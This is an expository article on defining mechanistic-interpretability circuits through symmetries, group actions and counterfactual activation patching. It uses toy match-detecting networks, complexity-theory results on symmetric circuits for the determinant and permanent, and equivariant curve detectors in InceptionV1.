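# Defining neural network circuits by symmetries and counterfactuals

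## Circuits, counterfactual inputs and symmetries

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. In this field, a circuit is the part of a network that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. For example, if a sentence describes John and Mary going to a shop and John then handing somebody a drink, a language model will usually name Mary as the recipient. The circuit for that behaviour is the part of the model that makes it predict "Mary" rather than "John".

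Researchers have published many circuits without agreeing on what a circuit is. Some proposals for a more precise definition specify symmetries, which are changes to an input that should not affect what the circuit does. Others draw on the theory of causation and use counterfactuals, which here means rerunning the network with some of its internal values taken from a different input and checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

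### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output in steps. Its computational graph has a node for each step and an arrow wherever the result of one step feeds into another. An activation is a node's value on a given input, which can be a number or a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the nodes are often attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and multi-layer perceptrons, which transform the information at each word separately. These components all add their results to a shared running total, the residual stream, so researchers can split the model's internal state into contributions from individual components.

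Researchers still dispute whether those are the right nodes. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the same problem with attention heads. Many researchers therefore use features as nodes instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, such as a direction, whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, uses the word for a property of the input itself, such as a piece of text being Python code. Neither definition requires a feature to be one of the factors that generated the data, a point that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*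 (2026) makes about the field in general.

Neurons may yet prove to be a useful unit of analysis. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire has claimed that most neurons in larger language models have one main function after all. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important and some of the reaction to it overblown. The choice between neurons and features affects the definition of "circuit", because a subgraph of neurons and a subgraph of features are different objects.

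### No agreed definition

Nanda describes a circuit, in the usual informal sense, as "the sub part of a model that does some understandable computation" to turn earlier interpretable features into later ones. He also calls circuit a "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term".

More formal definitions differ from one another. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph C ⊆ G, where G is the directed acyclic graph of a fixed computation. The circuit's nodes may be whole components or features, and its edges represent the flow of information. In *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the nodes are neurons and the edges are the weighted connections between them. *What is a circuit?*, a question on an online forum, contrasts the subgraph definition with one in which a circuit is a sequence of operations on features. A reply to the question described the known circuits as generally not crisp.

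Under the subgraph definitions, a whole network qualifies as a circuit for anything it does, because every network is a subgraph of itself. Requiring that the parts contribute to the behaviour hardly narrows the definition, since, as Nanda remarks, almost every part of a model normally contributes a bit. In practice, what counts as a circuit depends mostly on the test of success, and Barez and colleagues describe two research programmes with different tests. Some researchers collect a dataset of queries that exercise a capability and look for a minimal set of components that recovers the model's performance on it. Others take one query and trace how features combine to produce the answer. The two approaches won't necessarily return the same subgraph for the same behaviour.

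Complaints about this are recent and fairly similar. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, find "no shared formal representation for what circuits compute". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, complain that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, where an interpretation is the algorithm that researchers attach to a circuit.

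One could reply that working sciences get by with loose terms. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want mechanistic interpretability to be the biology of deep learning, and biologists have got a great deal done while arguing over the word "species". But interpretability researchers already disagree in ways that the loose definition cannot resolve, and a good formal one ought to settle at least these questions:

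- What counts as a circuit? The definition should exclude the whole network, or say why it may stay in, and should fix whether the nodes are neurons, heads or features.
- When is a claim about a circuit false? A hypothesis, meaning a claim about which components matter and what each one computes, should forbid some experimental result, and two laboratories should agree on which.
- When are two circuits the same? *Certified Circuits* (2026) relays a finding about EAP-IG, an automatic method for discovering circuits in transformers: its circuits changed markedly when researchers merely paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. Without a standard of sameness, nobody can say whether the method erred or the model really uses different machinery for different wordings.

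### Two networks with the same outputs

The small example below illustrates the difficulty. Its networks were invented for this text rather than trained, and trained ones would look messier.

Each input is a triple (a, b, c), where a and b are each 0, 1 or 2 and c is 0 or 1, so there are 18 possible inputs. The task is to output 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise, so c is irrelevant.

Network A has three match detectors, m₀, m₁ and m₂. Detector m_k is 1 if a = b = k, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the sum m₀ + m₁ + m₂. On the input (1, 1, 0), for example, the detectors are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is 1.

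Network B has a single intermediate value, d = (a − b)², and outputs 1 if d = 0 and 0 otherwise. On (1, 1, 0) it computes d = 0 and outputs 1. On (0, 2, 0) it computes d = 4 and outputs 0.

The two networks give the same output on all 18 inputs, 1 for six of them and 0 for the other twelve. But Network A checks three specific cases, while Network B measures a distance. Philosophers would call the networks extensionally equal (same outputs) and intensionally different (different procedures), and *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that mechanistic interpretability aims to find the procedure. If so, a circuit cannot be defined by inputs and outputs alone.

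### Interventions and counterfactual inputs

To study what happens inside the network, researchers intervene while it runs. After it computes an activation, they overwrite that activation and let the rest of the computation continue.

The crudest form is ablation, which overwrites a component with a fixed value that carries no information about the current input, commonly zero or the component's average over many inputs. The choice of value can change the network's score. Setting d to 0 in Network B makes the output 1 on every input, which is correct for 6 of the 18 inputs. Setting d to its average over those inputs, 4/3, makes the output 0 on every input, which is correct for 12. The average also puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself, because d never equals 4/3 on a real input.

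An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, runs the network on one input while setting some component to the value it has on another input, which avoids made-up values. Experimenters choose the second input, called the counterfactual input, to differ from the first in a particular respect. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the counterfactual inputs in its datasets so that it can compare methods by a common standard.

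Both networks output 1 on the input (1, 1, 0) and on the counterfactual input (0, 0, 0), because both inputs contain a match. In Network B, d is 0 on both, so replacing it with its counterfactual value changes nothing. In Network A, m₁ is 1 on the input and 0 on the counterfactual, and replacing m₁ alone with its counterfactual value changes the output to 0. Replacing all three detectors together leaves the output at 1. These interventions reveal a difference between the networks that comparing their outputs without intervening could not, but only if one detector is replaced alone.

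*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* defines "counterfactual" more exactly. Given an observed input x, an output y and a chosen component v, the counterfactual output is what the system would have produced had v taken the value v′ while all other external factors stayed the same. The paper writes this as y with the subscript v ← v′. In medicine or economics, the counterfactual output has to be inferred, since nobody can give the same patient both treatments. In a neural network, researchers can compute it by running the network again with v set to v′. This is a large part of why causal definitions appeal to interpretability researchers. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) even recommends that the field adopt the causal meaning of "mechanism", a chain of causes leading from one event to another.

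The choice of counterfactual input strongly affects what an interchange can show. With (1, 2, 0) in place of (0, 0, 0), the match disappears, and carrying over either m₁ in Network A or d in Network B turns the output to 0, so the two networks look alike. With (1, 1, 1), only c differs. No intermediate value changes in either network, so no swap has any effect, as the hypothesis "c does not matter" predicts.

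### Groups, orbits and level sets

That last prediction is a claim of symmetry. A symmetry is a transformation that preserves some structure. We have to specify which structure, because a transformation can preserve a network's output and still change the computation that produces it. Mathematicians describe symmetries with groups. The definitions below follow *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), except for the definition of a level set, which is standard. All the examples use the group of shifts by 0, 1 or 2 with wrap-around, so that 2 + 1 = 0.

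| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Group | A set G with an associative way of combining two elements, an identity element, and an inverse for each element | Shift by 1 and then by 2, and everything is back where it started |
| Group action | A rule by which each g in G sends an input x to an input gx, consistently with the way group elements combine | Shift by 1 sends (a, b, c) to (a + 1, b + 1, c) |
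| Orbit | All the inputs gx that the group can reach from one input x | From (0, 1, 0) the shifts reach (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0) |
| Level set | All the inputs to which a function gives the same value | The six inputs with a = b, for the output |
| Invariance | f(gx) = f(x) | Shifting a and b together never makes or breaks a match |
| Equivariance | f(gx) = g f(x), where G also acts on the values of f | The detectors read 1, 0, 0 on (0, 0, 0) and 0, 1, 0 on (1, 1, 0): the shift moves the 1 along |

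Interpretability researchers also use "equivariance" more loosely. Nanda applies it to any family of distinct but analogous neurons, such as detectors for lines at different angles, whether or not the family satisfies an exact equation.

Orbits and level sets are easy to confuse. The shifts divide the 18 inputs into six orbits of three. Because the shifts don't change the output, each orbit lies inside one level set. Two orbits make up the level set for output 1, and four make up the level set for output 0. The function alone determines its level sets, so choosing a different group can change the orbits but not the level sets. Any function is invariant under every shuffle of inputs within its level sets, so saying that a network has a symmetry is uninformative unless one also specifies the transformation and explains why it matters.

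Intermediate values also have level sets, and these again differ between the networks. The values 0, 1 and 4 of d divide the inputs into sets of 6, 8 and 4. Detector m₁ divides them into sets of 2 and 16. A hypothesis about what a component computes amounts to a claim about which inputs give it the same value.

Counterfactual experiments can test the symmetries that a hypothesis claims. If the hypothesis treats two inputs as interchangeable for a component, then swapping that component's activation between them should preserve the behaviour. Doing this for every component in the hypothesis rebuilds the behaviour entirely from activations taken on other inputs, which is called counterfactual reconstruction.

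### Symmetries and counterfactuals together

A circuit could naturally be defined by its subgraph, the transformations that should leave each part of the subgraph unchanged, and the counterfactual swaps that should therefore leave the behaviour intact. No published text appears to define circuits this way, though a few come close.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) come closest. They argue that existing definitions of interpretability give no guidance on how to test or design for it, and that useful definitions should take the form of symmetries. They hypothesise that four such symmetries are enough. They also bring interventions and counterfactuals into the same probabilistic framework. They define what makes a model interpretable, but do not say which part of an existing model is the circuit for a behaviour.

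*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives a condition for interpretability that we can apply to the two toy networks. Let κ(z) be the human concepts present in a representation z. A model f is interpretable with respect to those concepts if f(gz) = f(z) for every transformation g near z that preserves them, meaning κ(gz) = κ(z). The output may therefore depend only on the concepts. If the only concept is "a equals b" and we apply the condition to the whole set of inputs, Networks A and B both pass, because their outputs depend only on that concept. This may be enough for someone designing a model, but not for someone looking for a circuit, because the condition misses the one difference between the two networks.

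A third near miss, *Symmetries and Causality* (2026), uses group actions to define causal mechanisms, but in causal inference rather than in neural networks. According to an appendix, the theory relies only on the orbits, and the appendix gives an alternative definition of a mechanism without the group. The paper still uses groups, partly because they are the standard treatment of symmetry in physics and partly because they encode models compactly.

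Several lines of work each develop part of this idea for circuits. Causal scrubbing starts from a hypothesis about which inputs are interchangeable and swaps activations accordingly. Causal abstraction tests whether a network and a simple algorithm respond alike to matching interventions, which doesn't require a group. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) finds that networks trained to multiply group elements learn to be equivariant. Sun and Toneva test whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it, on the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. All of these approaches face the problem of non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations pass the same test equally well.

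## Invariant outputs and symmetric computations

Researchers can describe a component by listing its value on every input, or by naming the input changes that leave its value the same. Naming the changes is usually shorter. For the toy Networks A and B, a full list of outputs has 18 entries, but the symmetries fit in one sentence. Relabeling the values 0, 1 and 2 in any way, swapping a and b, or flipping c leaves the output unchanged. Researchers can also use symmetries to make predictions about inputs that nobody has run, and to identify information that the component discards.

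Invariance does not determine the values themselves. A network that outputs 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match is invariant to exactly the same changes as Networks A and B. At best, invariance determines a component up to a renaming of its values, and often it determines much less.

### Every function is invariant under something

For any function f on a finite set of inputs, let G_f be the set of all permutations that send each input to one with the same value of f. G_f is a group, because composing two of these permutations or inverting one also preserves the value of f. By construction, f is invariant under G_f.

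If two inputs x and y are in the same level set of f, the permutation that swaps them and leaves every other input unchanged belongs to G_f, so x and y are in the same orbit. The orbits of G_f are therefore the level sets of f.

This argument holds for any f, whether it is a table of random numbers or an elegant algorithm. Showing that a component is invariant under G_f shows only which inputs share a value.

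In the toy example, the level sets have 6 and 12 members, so G_f has 6! × 12! = 344,881,152,000 elements. Most of them are arbitrary shuffles, such as the one that exchanges (0, 1, 0) with (2, 0, 1) and leaves the other 16 inputs fixed. But the same two orbits come from only 24 transformations. Each one relabels the three values (6 ways), may swap a and b (2 ways), and may flip c (2 ways). A suitable relabelling turns any matching pair into any other matching pair and any mismatched pair into any other mismatched pair, and flipping c when needed makes the c values agree.

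A function is invariant under a group if and only if it is constant on each of the group's orbits. Invariance under the 24 transformations and invariance under all 344,881,152,000 are therefore equivalent claims about the output. The 24 are still the better description because we can write them down before knowing anything about f, so the claim could turn out to be false. They are also easy to check. We only need to test the exchange of 0 and 1, the exchange of 1 and 2, the swap and the flip, since combinations of these four produce all the others.

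Because of the restriction, a complete list of the permitted transformations that leave a component unchanged does not always identify the component. Network B's intermediate value d = (a − b)² is unchanged by eight of the 24 transformations, namely any combination of exchanging the labels 0 and 2, swapping a and b, and flipping c. Network A's detector m₁, which is 1 only when a = b = 1, is unchanged by the same eight, yet the two components have different level sets. The list can also omit changes to the input that don't affect a component. For example, d is 0 on both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), but none of the eight transformations turns one of these inputs into the other.

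### Choosing the transformations

The most obvious source for a restricted set of transformations is the task. Renaming the vertices of a graph does not change whether the graph is connected, and a mirror image of a cat still shows a cat. Choosing transformations this way assumes that the network has learned the task rather than a shortcut that works on the training data, and that the person choosing them has understood the task. Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) point out in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* that a digit classifier should not be invariant under rotation by 180 degrees, because it would confuse 6 with 9.

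We could also permit all transformations that preserve a chosen set of human concepts, as *The Standard Interpretable Model* does for nearby transformations. If the only concept is "a equals b" and we include all 18 inputs, the permitted transformations are all 344,881,152,000 elements of G_f. In this case, the only restriction comes from the choice of concept. This approach also assumes that somebody has already found the right concepts.

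The architecture also supplies transformations. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so shifting the image shifts the layer's response, except near the edges. Activation functions limit which transformations are possible. Many networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives an elementary proof of the known result that if invertible matrices A and B satisfy ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for all x, then A = B, and A can only permute the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. In a ReLU network whose layers all respect a symmetry, the symmetry must therefore act on the hidden neurons in this way. This narrows the search a great deal, but it is less helpful to researchers whose nodes are features rather than individual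 neurons.

### Approximate invariance

Trained networks rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so researchers need a measure of how far a component is from being invariant. Blais, Weinstein and Yoshida (2011), in *Partially Symmetric Functions are Efficiently Isomorphism-Testable*, provide one for functions of n bits. The symmetric influence of a set J of input variables is the probability that a random reordering of those variables changes the output on a random input:

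SymInf_f(J) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(πx)],

where x is uniform over all inputs and π is uniform over the permutations that move only variables in J. The more familiar notion of influence redraws the variables at random instead of reordering them. That is less useful for functions with symmetries, because, as *Local Correction with Constant Error Rate* (2012) explains, such functions typically depend on every variable. In a majority vote, every vote can matter, but the order of the votes never does.

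Blais and colleagues prove that symmetric influence lies between one and two times the distance from f to the nearest function that is exactly symmetric in J, where distance is the fraction of inputs on which the two functions differ. The same bound holds for any finite group of transformations. A random group element sends an input to a uniformly random member of its orbit. If the most common value of f in an orbit occurs with frequency p, the nearest invariant function takes that value on the whole orbit and differs from f on a fraction 1 − p of it. The probability that f takes different values on two random members of the orbit is between 1 − p and 1 − p², and 1 − p² is at most 2(1 − p).

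When all 24 transformations are equally likely, the output of either toy network scores 0, while detector m₁ scores 4/27 (about 15%) and d scores 8/27 (about 30%). The nearest invariant function differs from m₁ on 1/9 of the inputs and from d on 2/9, as the bound requires.

A low score can be misleading for three reasons. First, it is an average, so it can hide one transformation that always changes the component's value among many that never do. For d, relabelling causes all the changes, and the swap and the flip cause none. Second, the score depends on the distribution of inputs, and transforming a natural sentence can easily produce one that nobody would write. Third, the score measures whether a component's value changed, but not whether anything elsewhere in the network changed to match. When we exchange the labels 1 and 2, m₁ and m₂ exchange values, but nothing in Network B compensates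 for the change in d.

### Symmetric circuits

Complexity theory has a precise definition for this difference. A circuit in that field is a graph of gates, each of which holds an input variable or a constant, or performs an operation such as addition on the values that reach it. Suppose a group G permutes the input variables. An automorphism that extends an element σ of G is a one-to-one rearrangement of the gates that

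- moves the input gates as σ moves the variables, and leaves constants in place;
- sends every wire to a wire;
- sends every gate to a gate with the same operation.

In *Symmetric Arithmetic Circuits*, Dawar and Wilsenach (2021) call a circuit G-symmetric if every input permutation σ in G extends to an automorphism of the circuit. If the automorphism maps gate g to gate h, then h has the same value on the permuted input as g has on the original. The single output gate is mapped to itself, so the function the circuit computes is invariant under G.

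To apply the definition to the toy networks, we give each value its own input gate. For example, a₁ is 1 when a = 1 and 0 otherwise. Relabelling then permutes the input gates. In Network A, detector m_k multiplies a_k by b_k. Exchanging the labels 1 and 2 exchanges a₁ with a₂, b₁ with b₂ and m₁ with m₂, and maps every wire to a wire. Swapping a and b exchanges a_k with b_k and leaves the detectors in place. Flipping c moves only unconnected gates. Network A is therefore symmetric under all 24 transformations.

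Network B is not. Exchanging 1 and 2 turns (0, 1, 0) into (0, 2, 0), and d goes from 1 to 4. An automorphism would have to send d to a node that has the value 1 after the exchange, and the network has no such node. Renaming the values of d does not help either, because the same exchange turns (1, 2, 0) into (2, 1, 0), on which d remains 1. The exchange therefore sends some inputs with d = 1 to inputs with d = 1 and others to inputs with d = 4, so we cannot work out the new value of d from the old value alone.

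Requiring every component to be invariant would exclude Network A and most other sensible designs. Mouli and Ribeiro use a standard criterion, by which a linear neuron (one that adds up its inputs with fixed weights) is invariant under a finite group exactly when averaging its weights over the group leaves them unchanged. For the gates a₀, a₁, a₂, b₀, b₁ and b₂, a neuron invariant under every relabelling must give equal weight to the three a gates and equal weight to the three b gates. Exactly one gate of each kind is on, so the neuron has the same value on every input and is useless. A useful first layer here must therefore contain neurons that relabelling affects. A symmetric circuit can contain them, provided that relabelling turns each such neuron into another one.

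The components of a symmetric circuit still have invariances. Anderson and Dawar (2014), in *On Symmetric Circuits and Fixed-Point Logics*, say that a set of elements supports a gate if every permutation that fixes those elements also fixes the gate. Detector m₁ has the support {1}, because swapping the labels 0 and 2 leaves it fixed. They show that if a symmetric circuit takes graphs on n vertices as input and has s gates, where n is large enough and s is less than exponential in n, then every gate has a support of size at most on the order of log s / log n. If s is bounded by a power of n, this bound is a constant, so each gate can single out only a bounded number of vertices, and permuting the others leaves it fixed.

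### What symmetry costs

An invariant function always has some symmetric circuit. For example, we could run six copies of Network B side by side, one for each relabelling of the values, and output 1 if all six compute a distance of 0. Relabelling the input would then permute the copies. The new network is symmetric under relabelling, but it still measures distances, so symmetry does not determine the algorithm. With k possible values instead of three, this construction needs k! copies.

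Anderson and Dawar compare circuits that decide properties of graphs and only need to give invariant answers with circuits that are themselves symmetric. They prove that converting invariant circuits into symmetric ones sometimes requires an increase in size that grows faster than any power of n, even if the symmetric circuits may use gates that take a majority vote.

The clearest results concern the determinant and the permanent of an n × n matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of n entries. The permanent is the sum of all n! of these products. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products (for n ≥ 2). For a 2 × 2 matrix, the permanent is x₁₁x₂₂ + x₁₂x₂₁ and the determinant is x₁₁x₂₂ − x₁₂x₂₁. Applying the same permutation to the rows and columns changes neither.

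Gaussian elimination, the usual fast method for the determinant, does not give a circuit that is symmetric under these permutations. Dawar and Wilsenach use an older method due to Le Verrier. Their circuit computes the powers X, X², …, Xⁿ of the matrix, takes the trace s_k of each power (the sum of its diagonal entries), and combines the traces by the recurrence

p_i = (1/i)(p_{i−1}s₁ − p_{i−2}s₂ + … ± s_i), with p₀ = 1.

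The last term, p_n, is the determinant. If σ permutes the rows and columns, the gate for entry (i, j) of X^k moves to the gate for entry (σ(i), σ(j)), and every gate from the traces onward stays fixed. The circuit is therefore symmetric, and its size grows only polynomially in n.

Dawar and Wilsenach prove that every family of symmetric circuits for the permanent has exponential size. Their proof uses the permanent to count a graph's perfect matchings, which are ways of pairing up all its vertices along its edges. They construct pairs of graphs that have different numbers of perfect matchings but that a standard procedure for comparing graphs cannot distinguish, and show that smaller symmetric circuits cannot distinguish them either. As a step in the proof, they convert arithmetic circuits into circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. A threshold gate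 is a crude neuron, so the difficulty is not limited to circuits that add and multiply.

The gap between the permanent and the determinant is unusual. Multilinear formulas, for example, need more than polynomial size for both, as *Symmetric Algebraic Circuits and Homomorphism Polynomials* (2025) notes. In *Lower Bounds in Algebraic Complexity via Symmetry and Homomorphism Polynomials*, Dwivedi, Pago and Seppelt (2026) say they know of no other restricted model in which the permanent is provably hard while the determinant stays easy. They also stress that the lower bound concerns orbit size, the largest number of gates that the symmetries can turn into one another. A symmetric circuit for the permanent must therefore contain an exponentially large set of interchangeable gates, even if its total size is unlimited.

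Requiring circuits to have more symmetry can make the determinant hard to compute too. The determinant does not change when we apply even permutations (those made up of an even number of swaps) to the rows and, independently, to the columns. *Lower Bounds for Symmetric Circuits for the Determinant* (Dawar and Wilsenach, 2021) proves that circuits symmetric under all of these permutations have exponential size. The table gives the paper's summary of the known bounds for matrices of, say, rational numbers.

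| Permutations that the circuit must respect | Determinant | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most about n³ | at most about n²2ⁿ, at least about n² |
| The same permutation of rows and columns | at most about n⁴ | exponential |
| Even permutations of rows and columns, chosen separately | exponential | exponential |
| Any permutations of rows and columns, chosen separately | does not apply (the determinant can change sign) | exponential |

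A definition of neural network circuits by symmetries must specify which symmetries of the behaviour a mechanism has to respect. Breaking one of the others doesn't by itself make a circuit wrong. The determinant column shows why the definition can't require them all: a large network that computed determinants efficiently would then contain no mechanism for doing so, which is absurd.

Restricting a symmetric circuit's depth can force it to be much larger. *Depth Hierarchies for Symmetric Algebraic Circuits* (Dawar, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) shows that for every fixed depth Δ, there are polynomials that symmetric circuits of depth 2Δ + 3 can compute in polynomial size, while those of depth Δ need size at least n^{Ω(log n)}, which eventually exceeds every power of n. This restriction is relevant to transformers because they have a fixed number of layers.

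These theorems do not determine whether a particular network will be symmetric. They are about exact computation as n grows without limit, but a trained network has a fixed size, makes mistakes, and only has to do well on the inputs it receives.

### Symmetry in trained networks

Bökman and Kahl show that a neural network can be equivariant as a whole without being equivariant in every layer. Their counterexample has two inputs, a single hidden neuron that copies the first input if it is positive, and an output weight of 0. The output is always 0, so swapping the inputs does not change it, but the hidden neuron depends on the first input and no matching neuron depends on the second.

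This example is trivial, since deleting the useless neuron restores the symmetry. Bökman and Kahl prove that if a two-layer ReLU network with invertible square weight matrices is equivariant, then each of its layers is too. But invertibility prevents the network from discarding information between layers, and discarding information is a large part of what a classifier does.

A more realistic exception depends on the data. Suppose that every image in a collection contains some important feature in both its original and its mirrored orientation. A network can then detect the feature in only one orientation and still give the same output for an image and its mirror image. Its output is invariant on these data, although its computation isn't symmetric. Bökman and Kahl show that such a network can outperform a symmetric one when neurons are limited.

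They also tested image classifiers and found that networks trained on both flipped and unflipped images came close to symmetry in every layer. The networks came closest when training explicitly rewarded equal outputs for an image and its mirror image. Symmetric layers of this kind contain mirrored or rotated copies of features. The result is encouraging for the search for symmetric mechanisms, but the group of horizontal flips has only two elements, so two copies of any feature are enough. The permutations in the theorems about determinants form groups whose size grows faster than exponentially with n, and symmetry there may require too many copies for training to find it.

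### Repeated parts in causal diagrams

Symmetry can also mean that a computation contains several copies of the same part. For example, a program can compute factorials by the rule f(0) = 1 and f(n) = n × f(n − 1). We can draw this program as a causal diagram with a node for each intermediate result and an arrow wherever one result affects another. Each call to f adds the same nodes, which test whether n is 0, subtract, multiply, and choose between 1 and the product. The diagram for the recursive call is a copy of the diagram that contains it, so the full diagram is infinite, but we can describe it finitely by specifying the repeated part once. The program still finishes because, when n = 0, the result is 1 regardless of anything further down the diagram.

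Such a diagram gives counterfactual questions about a computation a definite meaning. For example, to find what f(5) would be if f(3) were 11, we overwrite the node for f(3) and leave the rest alone, which gives 5 × 4 × 11 = 220 instead of 120. This is the same operation as intervening on an activation in a neural network, but applied to a program.

The symmetry here is looser than an automorphism. Moving every call one step down maps the diagram onto a part of itself, but nothing lands on the first call, so the move has no inverse and belongs to no group. The repeated parts also don't have to correspond to a change of input that leaves the output unchanged. The factorial function, for example, has almost no interesting invariances. In Network A, the repeated parts do correspond to such a change, because the three detectors are copies of one part and relabelling permutes them.

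If a network uses one mechanism in twenty places, researchers need to understand it only once, so how much they have to explain depends on how much the network repeats. Some repetition comes from the architecture, because a transformer applies the same weights at every word position, and some may come from training. Repetition is harder to find than to define, partly because general methods for learning causal structure from data don't treat repeated parts specially. It is also unclear how far a preference for repetition differs from the usual preference for short programs. They differ in some cases, because a short program can generate a pattern that never repeats, such as the digits 123456789101112 and so on, which a preference for repeated parts would not favor.

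### Counterfactual invariance

Mouli and Ribeiro prove that invariance under a group and invariance under a counterfactual change are not always equivalent, although they sound like the same requirement. For an image, the first means that the answer stays the same if we rotate the picture, and the second means that the answer would have been the same had the camera been rotated.

Their model generates an input by applying a series of transformations to a hidden original, such as an upright digit. A random variable U_D selects the transformations that affect the correct label, and an independent variable U_I selects those that don't. The two kinds may be interleaved. The counterfactual input is what the process would have produced from the same hidden original and the same U_D but a different U_I. A representation, meaning any function Γ of the input, is counterfactually invariant if it takes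 the same value on the actual and the counterfactual input for every choice of U_I.

Ordinary invariance requires only that Γ stay the same when an irrelevant transformation acts on the finished input. In the toy example, let the irrelevant transformation exchange labels 1 and 2, and let the relevant one shift each label by 1 with wrap-around. If the hidden label is 1, the shift alone produces the actual input, 2. Exchanging 1 and 2 before the shift takes the label from 1 to 2 and then to 0, which is the counterfactual input. Now let Γ be a detector for the label 0. It has ordinary invariance because it is off for both 1 and 2, so exchanging them in the finished input doesn't change its output. But its output does change when the exchange happens before the shift, since it is off for the actual input and on for the counterfactual one.

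Counterfactual invariance always implies ordinary invariance, and Mouli and Ribeiro identify a condition under which the converse also holds. The irrelevant transformations must form a normal subgroup of the group generated by the relevant and irrelevant transformations together. This means that performing any transformation in the larger group, then an irrelevant one, and then undoing the first always gives an irrelevant transformation. An irrelevant change early in the process is therefore equivalent to some irrelevant change at the end. The condition fails when the exchange of 1 and 2 is irrelevant and shifts are relevant. It holds if these roles are reversed, and a test on finished inputs is then enough to establish counterfactual invariance.

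The theorem gives the conditions under which a transformation produces valid counterfactual inputs. Researchers often edit a finished prompt, for instance by replacing one name with another, and treat the result as what the prompt would have been if the name had been different. But if the name also affected choices made later in producing the text, such as a pronoun, the edited prompt is not the counterfactual one. A component could pass a test on edited prompts and still depend on something that was supposed to be irrelevant. Resampling tests, which replace a component's activation, have the same problem because the replacement still has to come from some chosen input.

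Mouli and Ribeiro developed the theory to train networks rather than inspect them. Their method starts from a list of known groups and treats invariance to all of them as mandatory unless the training data contradict it. They penalise departures from invariance and choose the strongest penalty that keeps validation accuracy within 5% of the best. They report that, in 12 image and sequence tasks, networks trained this way learned the largest set of invariances compatible with the data, even though the data contained no examples of the irrelevant transformations.

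They justify this by assuming that people who collect data vary whatever affects the label. If every picture in a collection is upright, they take this as a sign that orientation doesn't affect the label. This assumption is reasonable for a curated set of digits but much less so for text scraped from the internet, where nobody chose what to vary. Even with curated data, the researcher has to supply the list of groups.

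## Features and weights that transform with the input

Convolutional networks have symmetry under shifts built in. Standard ones have no built-in symmetry under changes of rotation, size or colour, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that they can learn it in training. They examined the neurons and weights of InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Many of its neurons were near copies of one another, each responding to a rotated, resized, mirrored or recoloured version of the same pattern. Olah and colleagues saw at least some such copies in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images.

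### Ten curve detectors

The best-known copies are ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves, and each prefers a different orientation.

Let f(x) be the list of their ten activations at one position in image x, and let g rotate the image by one step around that position. A curve that matched one neuron now matches the next, so f(gx) = g f(x), where g on the right shifts every entry of the list by one place. If only the third neuron responds to x, with an activation of 5, then only the fourth responds to gx, also with 5. Ten steps make a full turn, so the group is Z₁₀, the whole numbers from 0 to 9 with wrap-around addition.

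A pattern's symmetry limits how many distinct rotated copies of its detector there can be. A line looks the same after a 180-degree turn, so a family of line detectors repeats every 180 degrees instead of every 360. Detectors for hatched textures repeat every 90 degrees.

### Symmetric weights

Olah and colleagues trace these copies to the weights. Let a be a neuron in one layer and b a neuron in the next, and let T send each neuron to its transformed copy, moving its position in the image where necessary. The weights are symmetric under T if

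W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

If two pairs of neurons have the same relative relationship, the weight within each pair is the same. Convolutional layers are designed to satisfy this exactly for shifts. In InceptionV1, training made it approximately true for rotations as well.

Symmetric weights pass equivariance from one layer to the next. Suppose the first layer is equivariant, so that neuron T(a) responds to the transformed image gx exactly as a responds to x. The total input to T(b) on gx is the sum, over all a, of W(T(a) → T(b)) times the activation of T(a) on gx. Since W(T(a) → T(b)) = W(a → b), each term equals W(a → b) times the activation of a on x, so the sum is the total input to b on x. If b and T(b) also have the same bias, T(b) responds to gx as b responds to x. The weight condition is the counterpart of a circuit automorphism for circuits whose wires carry weights.

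The simplest circuits of this kind turn invariant features into equivariant ones. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Their input comes from one combination of neurons for high frequencies and another for low frequencies, neither of which depends much on direction. Each detector's weights select high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other, and this pattern rotates from one detector to the next.

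InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to green on one side and purple on the other, at various angles. A later neuron combines them to detect a green centre surrounded by purple. Rotating the image permutes the first group but leaves the later neuron in place, so T(b) = b, and the weights connecting it to each neuron in the group must be rotated copies of one another. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the previous weight pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged.

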